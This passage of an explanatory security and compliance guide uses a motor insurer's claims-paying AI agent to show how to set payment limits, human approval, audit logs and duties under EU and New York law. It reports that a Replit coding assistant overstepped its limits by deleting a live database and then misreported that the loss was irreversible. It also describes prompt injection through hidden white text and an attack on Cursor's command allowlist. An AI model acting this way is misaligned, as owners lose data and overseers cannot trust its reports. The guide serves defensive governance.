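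Neither limit would catch a small, steady error. If the agent overpaid every claim by €100, the extra cost would be less than €1,700 an hour, which is easy to miss among ordinary payments. After 30 days it would reach €1.2 million. To find such an error, someone has to sample paid claims and work out what each should have cost.

The limits also have to be enforced outside the agent, because an agent may not follow its instructions. Help Net Security recounts OWASP's example of a coding assistant from Replit, a software company, which deleted a live database in 2025 despite instructions to change nothing. It then invented thousands of records and wrongly reported that the deletion could not be reversed. No attacker was involved. An agent could likewise ignore an instruction in its prompt to pay no more than €1,470, so the payment system should refuse anything larger. Cyber Security News reports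 that OWASP recommends such "deterministic enforcement hooks", along with circuit breakers and kill switches, for highly autonomous agents.

OWASP also uses the Replit case to argue that safety and security teams should work together on agents. The permissions that let the assistant delete the database by mistake would have let an attacker do it on purpose. If the insurer's fraud team watched only for attackers and its IT team only for software faults, each might assume that a strange run of payments was the other's problem.

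### When human approval helps

Level 2 requires a person to decide high-impact cases. Having a person approve every payment may not be safer. A clerk who had to clear a day's 400 claims in one eight-hour shift would have 72 seconds for each, barely enough time to open the email, find the policy and compare the bank details. After a few hundred correct claims in a row, most people would probably stop looking closely.

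A manager can't tell from the approval rate whether a clerk has stopped reading the claims. Suppose one of the day's 400 claims is false. A careful clerk approves 399, or 99.75%, and a clerk who clicks without reading approves all 400. A better test is to plant some false claims, with their payments blocked at a later step, and count how many the clerk stops. If the insurer plants 20 in a month and the clerk stops five, the approval step is catching roughly a quarter of false claims, and the insurer shouldn't rely on that step when setting the payment limit.

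So the insurer should ask for approval less often and choose more carefully when to ask. Help Net Security describes two rules of thumb that can help. The researcher Simon Willison warns of a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker who can plant text in front of it can make it collect the data and send it out. Meta turned this into the "Agents Rule of Two", which lets an agent have any two of the three properties without human approval but requires a person to be involved if it has all three.

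The claims agent reads emails from strangers and looks up customers' policies. If a payment to an outside bank account counts as external communication, as seems prudent, the agent has all three properties and needs a person involved. The insurer could narrow the external communication by letting the agent pay only into accounts already in the policy records. The hidden line of white text from the earlier example, which supplied a new bank account, would then have no effect without a clerk's approval. A dishonest policyholder could still use a hidden instruction to inflate a claim, but the money would go to a known customer's account, and the limit would cap the amount.

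This also makes the clerk's job manageable. If 5% of claims came with new bank details, a clerk would have 20 to check a day and could spend up to 24 minutes on each, which is long enough to phone the customer on the number in the policy record. The clerk should work from the original email and the policy, because an agent's report can be wrong. In the Replit case, a person relying on the assistant's report would have wrongly believed that the data was gone for good.

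Approving routine actions automatically can be risky, as a flaw in the coding tool Cursor showed. Cursor had an allowlist of commands that could run without anyone's approval. According to Help Net Security, an attacker could tamper with the agent's working environment so that a harmless command on the list, such as "git branch", delivered malicious code. The allowlist made the attack easier because the commands the attacker needed were already approved. The insurer's list of known bank accounts has the same weakness. If the agent, or anyone who took it over, could edit the policy records, it could add an account and then pay into it. The agent's access to those records therefore has to remain read-only, as specified in the register.

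### Whether to keep agents to low-risk tasks

OWASP's model permits risky uses of agents if the governance is strong enough. The Five Eyes agencies are stricter. They advise keeping agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, as does the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and they make no exception for organisations with excellent oversight.

Some readers have softened the agencies' advice. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026), which combines that advice with OWASP's list of risks into one way of working, tells organisations to "start with" low-risk tasks and to assume unexpected behaviour until evaluation methods mature. On that reading the two approaches barely conflict, since an organisation would begin with easy tasks and take on harder ones as its governance improved. But the agencies' "only" is stricter than "start with", and an insurer that relied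 on the softer version could not fairly claim to be following their advice.

The main argument for the strict rule is that prompt injection has no reliable cure, and good governance doesn't change that. Under OWASP's approach, an organisation that overestimates its controls would give an agent too much freedom, whereas the agencies' rule limits the damage even when the controls fail. The agencies also suggest considering alternatives to agents, including simplifying or dropping a low-value process. For example, the insurer could replace emails about broken windscreens with an online form and let ordinary software pay a fixed amount. A hidden sentence couldn't mislead that software because it wouldn't use a language model.

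However, the agencies acknowledge that agents increasingly support mission-critical systems, which means many organisations already use them for more than low-risk tasks. A rule against such use is of limited use to organisations that won't stop. OWASP's model at least gives them a next step, and one of its two remedies, reducing the agent's autonomy, would bring them closer to what the agencies want.

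The claims agent's payment limits address "low-risk" fairly well, because money is easy to count and the insurer can decide in advance how much it could afford to lose. They do nothing about "non-sensitive". An agent that can read every policy record could leak them all without making a payment, and the insurer cannot take back leaked data as it might recover a mistaken transfer. A sensible compromise would be to allow small payments but have the software open only the record for the current claim. A fault would then expose about 17 customers' records in an hour instead of the whole database. The agencies would still reasonably object to the use of sensitive data, but the insurer would have a much smaller risk to defend.

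### Grading one's own governance

OWASP's model relies on organisations to grade themselves. Saleme, in *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, calls it the clearest picture of its kind but objects that neither of its scales records who checked the grade. A company that claims Level 3 because its own staff said so would be in the same cell as one that claims it because outsiders had attacked its agents and published the results.

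Organisations may overrate themselves when they grade their own controls. *AI governance gap*, which summarises research by the security company Cequence, reports that nearly every enterprise believes its agents have properly restricted access, but only a third have made sure of it. Cequence sells protection for agents, so it benefits from this finding. Still, the insurer's temptation to rate itself at Level 2 because of two good features shows how easily an organisation can overrate itself without anyone lying.

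Saleme would add a third scale for the type of evidence and borrows five classes from an evaluation of payment systems for agents. They can be applied to the insurer's statement that its agent cannot pay more than €1,470:

| Evidence class | What the tester does | What it would involve at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Reads the documents or settings | Finds the figure €1,470 in the payment system's settings |
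| E2 | Observes the response when a request comes in | Requests €1,600 and sees the system refuse |
| E3 | Observes what happens at settlement | Confirms with the bank that no money left the account |
| E4 | Replays the attack and checks whether its effects persist | Repeats the request with hidden instructions and altered messages |
| E5 | Confirms that separate contexts stay isolated, using cases that should pass and cases that should fail | Checks that one customer's claim cannot affect another's payment |

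Each class supports claims only up to a certain strength. For instance, a refusal at the entry point doesn't prove that the limit holds, because the money moves at a later stage that the tester hasn't checked. The classes are useful even without an outside assessor, since the insurer's own engineers could reach E3 by attempting a few oversized payments and checking the bank statement. Full outside testing of every agent would be expensive, and the invoice sorter probably doesn't justify it.

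The tiers have a different problem. They mostly describe who built and controls an agent, and only loosely how much harm it could do. If the insurer built a second agent to summarise the canteen menu, it would be in AT5 along with the one that pays claims. The handler's email assistant reads customers' messages, yet it is in AT0, the lowest tier. The tiers can also overlap, since a coding agent that a developer installed without permission fits both AT0 and AT4. The table is therefore a poor guide to which agent the insurer should deal with first, and the insurer would do better to rank its agents by possible loss and by the data they can reach.

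An agent's degree of autonomy is an uncertain guide to where security flaws turn up. VPN Central reports that, among the 53 agent projects in OWASP's survey, the number of published security warnings seemed to follow a project's popularity and activity as well as its autonomy. AutoGPT and n8n, which connects business software, each have about 183,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity. Cyber Security News lists AutoGPT as fully autonomous and n8n as semi-autonomous, yet Help Net Security counts 15 warnings for AutoGPT and 57 for n8n. These warnings reflect flaws that people have found and reported, which isn't the same as harm, and n8n has had six years of releases in which to collect them. The classification is also open to dispute, since Help Net Security puts AutoGPT among the semi-autonomous projects.

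No one has shown that organisations in green cells lose less to their agents than those in red ones. The levels are the informed judgement of people who work on agent security, and they're plausible, since an organisation that can stop an agent in minutes ought to lose less than one that needs a day. But the insurer can't use them to tell its board how much moving from Level 1 to Level 2 would cut losses. Its own calculation is better evidence of that, because the board can question each assumption and the insurer can test several of them, such as how long it takes to stop the payments.

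A grade can also go out of date quickly. Seven of the projects in OWASP's survey release updates at least daily, and one averaged a release every eight hours. An agent that depends on such software could gain a new ability between two quarterly reviews while its place in the table stayed the same. The insurer should therefore regrade the claims agent and redo the calculation whenever its model, tools or permissions change. The register already treats these changes as reasons for review.

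## Working out which laws apply

The insurer chose the payment limits, approvals and register described so far, but various laws require some of the same measures. Few of those laws mention AI agents, and Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the EU AI Act doesn't define the term. They argue that an agent's legal duties depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights it affects, not on how engineers built it. An agent that screens job applications may use the same model as one that summarises meetings, but the first falls under the Act's high-risk rules while the second mostly has to meet transparency rules.

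An organisation can find most of its duties by asking six questions about each agent in its register:

1. Is the organisation the agent's provider or its deployer?
2. What is the agent used for?
3. What personal data does it handle?
4. Which sector rules apply?
5. Where does the organisation operate?
6. Does anyone sell the agent as a product?

The insurer's register entry covers some of these questions, but it needs another field for the people the claims agent affects. They include policyholders, other drivers, garages and the clerks who handle referred cases. Nannini and colleagues regard the provider's basic task as making a full inventory of an agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

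### Provider or deployer

Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system professionally. The insurer built the claims agent and runs it, so the insurer is both provider and deployer.

Buying the language model from a vendor doesn't change this, because the Act regulates models and systems separately. The vendor is responsible for the model, and the insurer for the agent built on it. The insurer could also become a model provider if it retrained the vendor's model heavily enough. The Commission's non-binding threshold, cited by Nannini and colleagues, is a third of the computing power used for the original training. A motor insurer is unlikely to reach that by fine-tuning a model on old claims.

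The claims handler's email assistant has an outside provider, so the insurer is at most its deployer. The handler uses the assistant for the insurer's work, so the insurer would be unwise to rely on the argument that it isn't a deployer because nobody authorised the tool.

A provider also has to define what its system is for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) derive this "intended purpose" from the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If those materials present a system as useful for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat it as intended for those uses too. A single disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough when the marketing suggests otherwise. The "purpose" line in the insurer's register may therefore matter legally, and a specific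 entry such as "pay motor claims" is safer than a broad one such as "assist staff".

A company's legal role can change after it buys a system. If the insurer used a general search tool to rank job applicants, the tool would become a high-risk system and the insurer would take on the provider's duties.

### Whether paying motor claims is high-risk

A system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. It can be a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of such a product. Or its intended purpose can appear in Annex III, a closed list of uses that includes recruitment and credit scoring.

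The only insurance uses on that list are assessing people's risk and setting their prices for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) state that motor insurance is not covered. They also exclude claims management in health insurance, because deciding whether a claim is valid and how much to pay is different from assessing risk or setting a price. The claims agent is therefore outside the list on both grounds.

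The Commission published the guidelines in draft on May 19 and opened them for comment until June 23, according to Lehtmets (2026), who writes a newsletter on insurance regulation. Even a final version would not bind the courts. But the insurer has little reason to worry, since the only types of insurance that Annex III itself mentions are life and health.

A small extra feature could make the agent high-risk. Suppose the insurer let it send referred claims to whichever clerk had worked fastest that month. The employment section of the high-risk list covers allocating work according to individual behaviour, but not according to who is on shift or has the right qualification. It also covers systems that monitor or evaluate workers, so an AI system that scored clerks on how many planted false claims they caught would probably be high-risk. A manager who counted them in a spreadsheet would not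 be using an AI system.

The insurer could not avoid the classification by having a manager confirm each allocation. The European Commission looks at a system's purpose, which a human reviewer doesn't change. Splitting the work among several agents wouldn't help either, because the Commission would assess linked agents as one system if together they served a high-risk purpose.

If the insurer did build such a feature, four articles of the Act would bear most directly on its security:

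- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system, monitor it and stop it.
- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to outsiders who try to change the system's behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. That description fits prompt injection.
- Article 26 applies to deployers. The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises it: they must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and inform people subject to its decisions.

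Nannini and colleagues explain that Article 14 of the Act requires the ability to intervene only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, so a person need not approve every action. Checking afterwards may be enough for a harmless action, but not for an irreversible one that would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They also argue that a model may have learned in training to evade oversight, which is another reason to enforce controls from outside the model.

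IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams often offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It would look instead for a named reviewer with authority to decide, set conditions for stepping in, a way to escalate problems and a record of what happened.

### AI Act duties that apply to ordinary agents

Some of the Act's rules still apply to the claims agent. The ban on certain practices covers every AI system, and the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* singles out harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people as particularly relevant to agents. A claims agent that pressed a confused elderly customer to accept half of what the policy promised could come close to violating the ban.

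If the agent writes to customers, the insurer must also design it to tell them they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, notes that the notice must come at the start of the first interaction. The rule doesn't cover an agent that talks only to another machine. With some exceptions, providers of text-generating systems must also mark their output in a form that software can detect. The notice won't stop an attacker, but a customer who knows that software wrote the email may be quicker to question a strange request.

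The insurer also has to take measures that help its staff understand AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, relaxed this duty, which previously required organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI.

### Personal data and automatic refusals

Most kinds of agent handle personal data, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to far more of them than the AI Act's high-risk rules do. The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk and limits access to the personal data necessary for the purpose. The insurer therefore has a legal as well as a practical reason to let the agent open only the policy record for the current claim.

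The legal position of the volunteer's MCP server depends on where the data goes. If the insurer runs the volunteer's code on its own machines, the volunteer receives no customer data. If the code sends claims through the volunteer's computer, the volunteer is probably processing personal data for the insurer without the contract that the GDPR requires. The two arrangements could look identical in a register that recorded only the tool's name.

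Some motor claims mention injuries. Health data has extra protection under the GDPR, and the restrictions on automated decisions are tighter when a decision relies on it. The insurer could have a clerk handle every claim that mentions an injury, but the agent would have to read the email to identify those claims, so the insurer needs a lawful basis for that reading too.

The harder question is whether the agent may refuse claims. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal very likely has such an effect, because it denies a customer money that the contract may entitle them to. A reduced payment probably does too, since paying €900 on a €1,500 claim means refusing €600.

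Article 22 allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. The insurer would struggle to show necessity, since a clerk could decide the refusals. Consent is valid only if customers are free to say no, so the insurer would have to keep clerks available anyway. If the insurer relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the customer obtain human review, give their side and contest the result.

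Having a clerk confirm the agent's refusals may not stop them from counting as automated decisions. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice considered a German agency that calculated credit scores for lenders. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. By the same reasoning, a court could treat the agent's recommendation as the decision if the clerk nearly always followed it.

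The simplest approach is to let the agent pay valid claims in full, up to its limit, and send every proposed refusal or reduction to a clerk, who would decide from the original email and the policy. Suppose this added 40 referrals a day to the 20 claims with new bank details. One clerk on an eight-hour shift would have eight minutes for each of the 60 cases. Giving each case the earlier 24 minutes would take three clerks. The business case for the agent should include that cost, because the review would be a legal duty.

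### Financial rules and critical services

A European insurer's most demanding security duties come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The law has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 17, 2025, with exemptions for some small ones. It does not single out AI agents, but it covers these firms' information and communications technology in general, which includes the claims agent.

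DORA makes the management body ultimately responsible for technology risk, so the head of claims can own the agent, but the board can't hand over its legal responsibility. The firm must identify and document its systems and what they depend on, limit access to what people and systems need, detect unusual activity, and test and approve changes before they go live. It must also test the systems behind its critical or important functions at least once a year. For an insurer, these functions almost certainly include paying claims.

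The duty to control changes can be hard to meet with an agent. If the vendor replaces the model overnight, the agent may behave differently before the insurer has tested or approved the change. The insurer could ask for a fixed model version and test the next one on past claims before switching. DORA also has detailed rules on suppliers' contracts and on reporting serious incidents, whether or not AI caused them.

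The NIS2 Directive sets similar duties for organisations in important sectors such as energy, transport and health care. Member states had to put it into national law by October 17, 2024. The directive requires measures such as access control, supply chain security and incident handling, and senior managers must approve and oversee them. Insurance isn't one of its listed sectors, so NIS2 does not apply to the claims agent. Banks are listed, but DORA's more specific rules on technology risk take precedence for them. An insurer with a subsidiary that sells managed IT services to other firms would need to check separately whether NIS2 applies to that subsidiary.

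The same agent could therefore need quite different paperwork in another industry. A hospital using it to pay small supplier invoices would look to NIS2, and a bank would look to DORA. Perhaps neither law would apply to a small online shop selling its own furniture.

### New York and other American states

The insurer's New York licence makes it subject to Part 500, the cybersecurity regulation of the state's Department of Financial Services. If the agent handles New York claims, or shares systems with the business that does, the insurer should assume that Part 500 covers the agent.

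Part 500 requires a risk assessment, an inventory of systems, limits on access and a policy for suppliers. The firm must review access privileges at least once a year and end them promptly when someone leaves. Every April, its highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must certify that the firm complied or acknowledge that it didn't, which gives both of them a strong reason to ask whether the register is accurate.

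The regulation also requires the firm to keep records for at least five years that are detailed enough to reconstruct material financial transactions. The AI Act's minimum for logs from high-risk AI systems is six months. But the claims agent's logs contain personal data, and the GDPR forbids keeping such data longer than necessary. The insurer could keep a record of the payment, the rule applied and the name of any approver for the full period, and delete the text of the customer's email earlier unless another requirement prevents it.

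Two widely discussed state laws don't bind the insurer. California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A chip performing a quadrillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that much work. Most of the law's duties, including publishing safety frameworks and reporting critical safety incidents, fall on developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, effective January 1, 2027, also targets large developers of frontier models.

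An insurer doesn't become a frontier developer by connecting someone else's model to a claims system. These laws may still help the insurer, since it can read what its vendor has to publish. But they don't require the vendor to check whether the insurer has set a sensible payment limit.

Colorado has replaced its law regulating companies that use AI. The 2024 AI Act never took effect in its original form. On May 14, 2026, the governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI delays it.

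Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the new law replaces the old internal governance requirements with transparency requirements and consumer rights. The new law also extends further into financial services and stops developers and deployers from using contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims. The insurer has no business in Colorado, so it can set the law aside for now. If it expanded there, it would have to explain more to customers, but the law contains little about securing an agent.

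### Federal attempts to override state laws

Some companies may put off complying with these state laws in the hope that Congress will override them. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would create a duty of care for AI firms, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

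These are proposals, and the state laws remain in place. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

Even if a bill passes, it might change little for the insurer. The House draft covers laws "targeting the development of AI models", which describes SB 53 much better than a rule on how firms use automated decisions. Part 500 is a general cybersecurity regulation for financial firms, so a ban on state AI laws would probably not affect it. The insurer would be unwise to postpone its New York work in the hope of federal relief.

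### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

US regulators can also act without an AI law. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on September 30, 2026, that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed. Two weeks later, *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency had subpoenaed both companies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and said they concerned possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency had begun the inquiry that summer and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

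The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, whatever technology is involved. A subpoena is a demand for information, not a finding that either company broke the law, but the inquiry shows what a regulator may ask for after an incident. A company that has promised safeguards should be able to produce records of them.

This could also matter to an ordinary deployer. If a shop tells customers that a person reviews every refund, but its agent refuses refunds on its own, the promise is deceptive however the AI laws are read. The FTC has less power over insurers, because federal law leaves most insurance regulation to the states. The claims agent would be more likely to draw the attention of New York's financial regulator, but the insurer should still compare its public statements with what the agent does.

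### Whether anyone sells the agent

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that companies put on the EU market. Manufacturers must design these products securely, supply them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and fix new ones during a support period. The insurer uses the claims agent internally and doesn't sell it, so the law seems irrelevant.

If the insurer gives policyholders a phone app for filing claims, the app may count as a product even though it is free. If the app's claims function can't work without the agent, the agent's processing may count as part of that product. The insurer should settle whether it does before connecting the app to the agent, because if it does, the duties would apply to software that the insurer's engineers had treated as internal.

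The volunteer is probably outside the Act, which exempts open-source software supplied non-commercially. If an attacker finds a flaw in that server, perhaps no one outside the insurer has a legal duty to repair it. A firm that sold the same code as a supported product would have that duty.

Selling the agent would bring in other laws. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people could seek compensation from its manufacturer for certain kinds of harm. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. If the insurer wants to license its claims agent to a smaller rival, it should go through all six questions again.

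### What applies now and what comes later

The Digital Omnibus postponed only part of the AI Act. The two main reasons given for the delay were that the technical standards were late and so were the national bodies that would assess high-risk systems. Steptoe, a law firm, stresses that the change didn't suspend duties already in force. The table shows how the dates affect the claims agent.

| Law | Main duty relevant to agent security | Date | Does it bind the claims agent? |
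|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Protect personal data; restrict automated decisions | In force since May 25, 2018 | Yes |
| New York's Part 500 | Control access, keep records, certify each year | In force; latest amendments complete since November 1, 2025 | Yes, if it serves the New York business |
| NIS2 | Manage cyber risk in listed sectors | National laws due by October 17, 2024 | No |
| DORA | Control, test and document technology | In force since January 17, 2025 | Yes |
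| AI Act: bans and staff knowledge | Avoid prohibited practices; support training | In force since February 2, 2025; training duty softened on July 27, 2026 | Yes |
| AI Act: transparency | Tell people they are dealing with AI | In force since August 2, 2026 | Yes, if it writes to customers |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Build and maintain secure products | Reporting since September 11, 2026; main duties from December 11, 2027 | No, unless it becomes part of a product |
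| AI Act: high-risk uses in Annex III | Logging, oversight, cybersecurity and deployer duties | Postponed from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 | No, unless its purpose changes |
| AI Act: high-risk regulated products | The same duties | Postponed from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 | No |

The AI Act's postponement changes almost nothing for the claims agent, because the laws that matter most here are DORA, the GDPR and Part 500. A manager who stopped the legal work because of the delay would miss them.

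The European Union's amended text would give a system that allocates work by clerks' speed more time to comply. A high-risk system already in service on December 2, 2027 comes under the new duties only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. An insurer might rush to launch before the 2027 date, but it would then have to avoid significant design changes. That is a poor plan for software whose tools and models change every few months, and old designs tend to become less secure.

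### Whether law written without agents in mind is enough

The European Commission thinks the existing definitions are sufficient because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, so the rules for both already apply. Nannini and colleagues agree. The Act defines an AI system by what it does, including operating with some autonomy and influencing its surroundings, and they find that an agent meets every part of the definition. A law that defines systems by what they do doesn't need rewriting for each new design. DORA has the same advantage, since it applied to the claims agent as soon as the insurer switched it on.

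However, the Commission calls its views preliminary, and not everyone accepts them. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in April that agents were covered "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*). MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reports that her comments raised doubts about whether an agent always qualifies as an AI system. The lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky had put questions to the Commission. The doubts probably matter little to the insurer, whose agent clearly fits the definition of an AI system.

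Other critics accept that the law covers agents but doubt that it works well for them. Nannini and colleagues describe earlier legal scholarship arguing that agents fit poorly with the Act's assumptions of a distinct product, a stable level of risk and parties with fixed roles, because agents adapt, pass work to others and act through a chain of tools. Nannini and colleagues also cite a report in which The Future Society, a policy organisation, predicted that the technical standards for the Act "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". In October 2025, a policy committee of the computing society ACM raised similar concerns about oversight.

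The provider of a high-risk system has to assess it before release, and may have to assess it again if an unplanned change affects compliance. Nannini and colleagues distinguish such changes from ordinary adaptation. An agent that chooses among documented tools is behaving as the provider expected, but one that retrains itself on new data in a way the provider didn't plan for may need reassessment. An agent is harder to classify if it gradually finds new ways to combine its tools, or if its memory slowly alters its decisions. A provider that can't detect this drift can't tell whether the system in use is still the one that was approved.

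They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot lawfully go on the EU market, and in April they called this the current legal position. The Omnibus has since delayed the relevant duties for Annex III systems until December 2027, so their conclusion now describes a future obstacle. It is also mixed evidence of a gap in the law, because a law that kept such agents off the market would cover them, and strictly. The problem would be that nobody yet has a reliable method for proving that an agent has stayed within its approved behaviour.

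Older security rules also fit agents poorly. Part 500 requires multi-factor authentication for individuals who use a firm's systems, but an agent is not an individual and can't confirm a login on a phone. The regulation also requires access reviews at least once a year, but a yearly review is too infrequent for many agents. An insurer could meet both requirements and still leave its agent with too much access. The regulation's broader duty to assess risk should cover this.

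The AI Act's list of uses leaves a different kind of gap. It reasonably selects systems mainly for their effect on people's safety and rights, but it takes little account of how much an agent can do. An agent that only ranks job applicants will need to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, while the claims agent will not, even though it has access to bank payments and every customer's policy. DORA and Part 500 fill most of that gap for an insurer. The furniture shop's refund agent could have similar powers on a smaller scale, but the shop might have no specific legal duty to secure it beyond the GDPR's protection of personal data.

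## Turning duties and risks into controls that can be checked

DORA, the GDPR and New York's Part 500 require the insurer to secure its claims agent, but none specifies when the payment software should refuse a payment. The insurer has to decide that itself and then prove that the software does refuse. Both are easier if the insurer takes one risk at a time and traces it to the record an auditor would read.

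### From a hidden instruction to a payment rule

In OWASP's terms, the email with the hidden white text and the new bank account is agent goal hijack (ASI01) leading to tool misuse (ASI02). The insurer should describe the risk as an event, such as "a hidden instruction makes the agent pay a stranger", because an engineer can't tell from the words "prompt injection" what to prevent. It should also state what the event could cost. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance on expressing technology risks in financial and other terms, so that executives can compare them with the firm's other risks. The insurer already has a figure, since its board is willing to lose €25,000 to a single fault.

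DORA requires limiting access to what a system needs, and the claims agent doesn't need to be able to pay into accounts outside the policy records without a clerk's approval.

The control puts that into software, along with the limits that the insurer has already worked out. The payment service, which sends instructions to the bank, applies three rules to every request from the agent's account:

- If the bank account differs from the one in the policy record, the service holds the payment for a clerk.
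- If the payments on one claim would add up to more than €1,470, the service refuses the latest one.
- If automatic payments would exceed €25,000 within an hour, the service stops all of them until a person restarts them.

The second rule has to cap the total of all payments on the claim. If the engineer capped each payment separately, a hidden instruction could trigger ten payments of €1,000 and each would pass.

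These rules run outside the language model, so nothing written in an email can change them. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's risk list for language-model applications, recommends "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and enforcing limits on what it can access, decide and do (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026). The head of claims should accept in writing, on the insurer's behalf, the remaining risk of inflated claims below the limit.

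### Testing the rule and recording the result

One test worth running is to email hidden instructions to a copy of the agent that has no access to real money. Passing it doesn't prove much, because a model that ignores an instruction in one wording may follow it in another.

A better test of the control skips the model. The engineer logs in to a test copy of the payment service with the agent's permissions and sends it requests directly, as if an attacker had already taken over the agent. The rules are ordinary software, so the same request in the same circumstances should always get the same answer. A short list covers the main cases:

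| Request | Correct result |
|---|---|
| €900 to the account in the policy record | Pays |
| €1,470 to the same account, on a new claim | Pays |
| €1,470.01 to the same account, on a new claim | Refuses |
| €900 to an account that isn't in the policy record | Holds for a clerk |
| €800 twice on one claim | Pays the first, refuses the second |
| Change the bank account in a policy record | Refuses |
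| Enough valid payments to exceed €25,000 in an hour | Stops all automatic payments |

The list includes payments that should succeed, because a broken service that refused everything would otherwise pass most of the test.

Once the control is running, each decision should leave a log entry. If the email with the white text arrived one night, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
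| Time | March 9, 2027, 02:14 |
| Claim and source | Claim 48213; email 90177 |
| Requested by | Claims agent's own account |
| Versions | Model, payment tool and payment rules, each with its number |
| Amount | €1,200; nothing paid on this claim before |
| Bank account requested | Ends in 7731 |
| Bank account in policy record | Ends in 0452 |
| Result | Held: accounts do not match |
| Follow-up | Clerk phoned the customer at 09:20; customer had not changed banks; clerk refused payment and told the fraud team |

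The payment service should write this entry because an agent's report of its own actions can be false, as in the Replit case. The entry includes the email's number but not its text, so the insurer can delete the email when the GDPR requires it and still keep the payment record.

### What an auditor would accept

The log entry shows that the control worked once. An auditor will also want to know whether the rules were well designed and whether they operated all year. The test results help answer the first question. To answer the second, the auditor would check the settings history for unapproved increases to the limit and compare the log with the bank statement.

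The bank statement is especially good evidence because the insurer doesn't write it. If the agent automatically pays 340 of 400 claims each day and refers the other 60, the statement will list 10,200 automatic payments in 30 days. Each should have a matching log entry, and a payment without one has bypassed the control. The same comparison could have exposed the merged payment commands in the earlier example, since those payments would have had no recorded approval.

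The auditor should compare all 10,200 payments across both records. If 1% of payments bypassed the rules, a random sample of 25 would have a 78% chance of including none of them, and the auditor would need to sample about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Both records are computer files, so comparing them in full is probably no harder than drawing a sample.

Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) lists evidence a firm should keep, including model documentation, logs, security settings and the results of tests on the system's output. The firm should be able to trace which model version was in use at any time. When it fixes a fault, it should keep security test results from before and after the repair. The guidelines also call for an assessment at least once a year, by people independent of the team that built or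 runs the system, and another after any significant change.

No list is guaranteed to satisfy a particular auditor, so the insurer should show its auditor a sample log entry before collecting a year of them. It can't later add a field that the software never recorded.

### Why a written policy fails on its own

Suppose the insurer instead adds a sentence to its security policy: "The claims agent shall verify payees and shall not exceed approved limits." The board approves it, the staff sign it, and an engineer copies it into the agent's prompt. On paper, the insurer has addressed the same risk and duty.

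When an email arrives with an attacker's instruction hidden in white text, the model may follow it instead of the policy, and the payment goes out. An auditor would later find a signed policy, a training record and a payment, but no evidence of whether anyone had compared the bank accounts.

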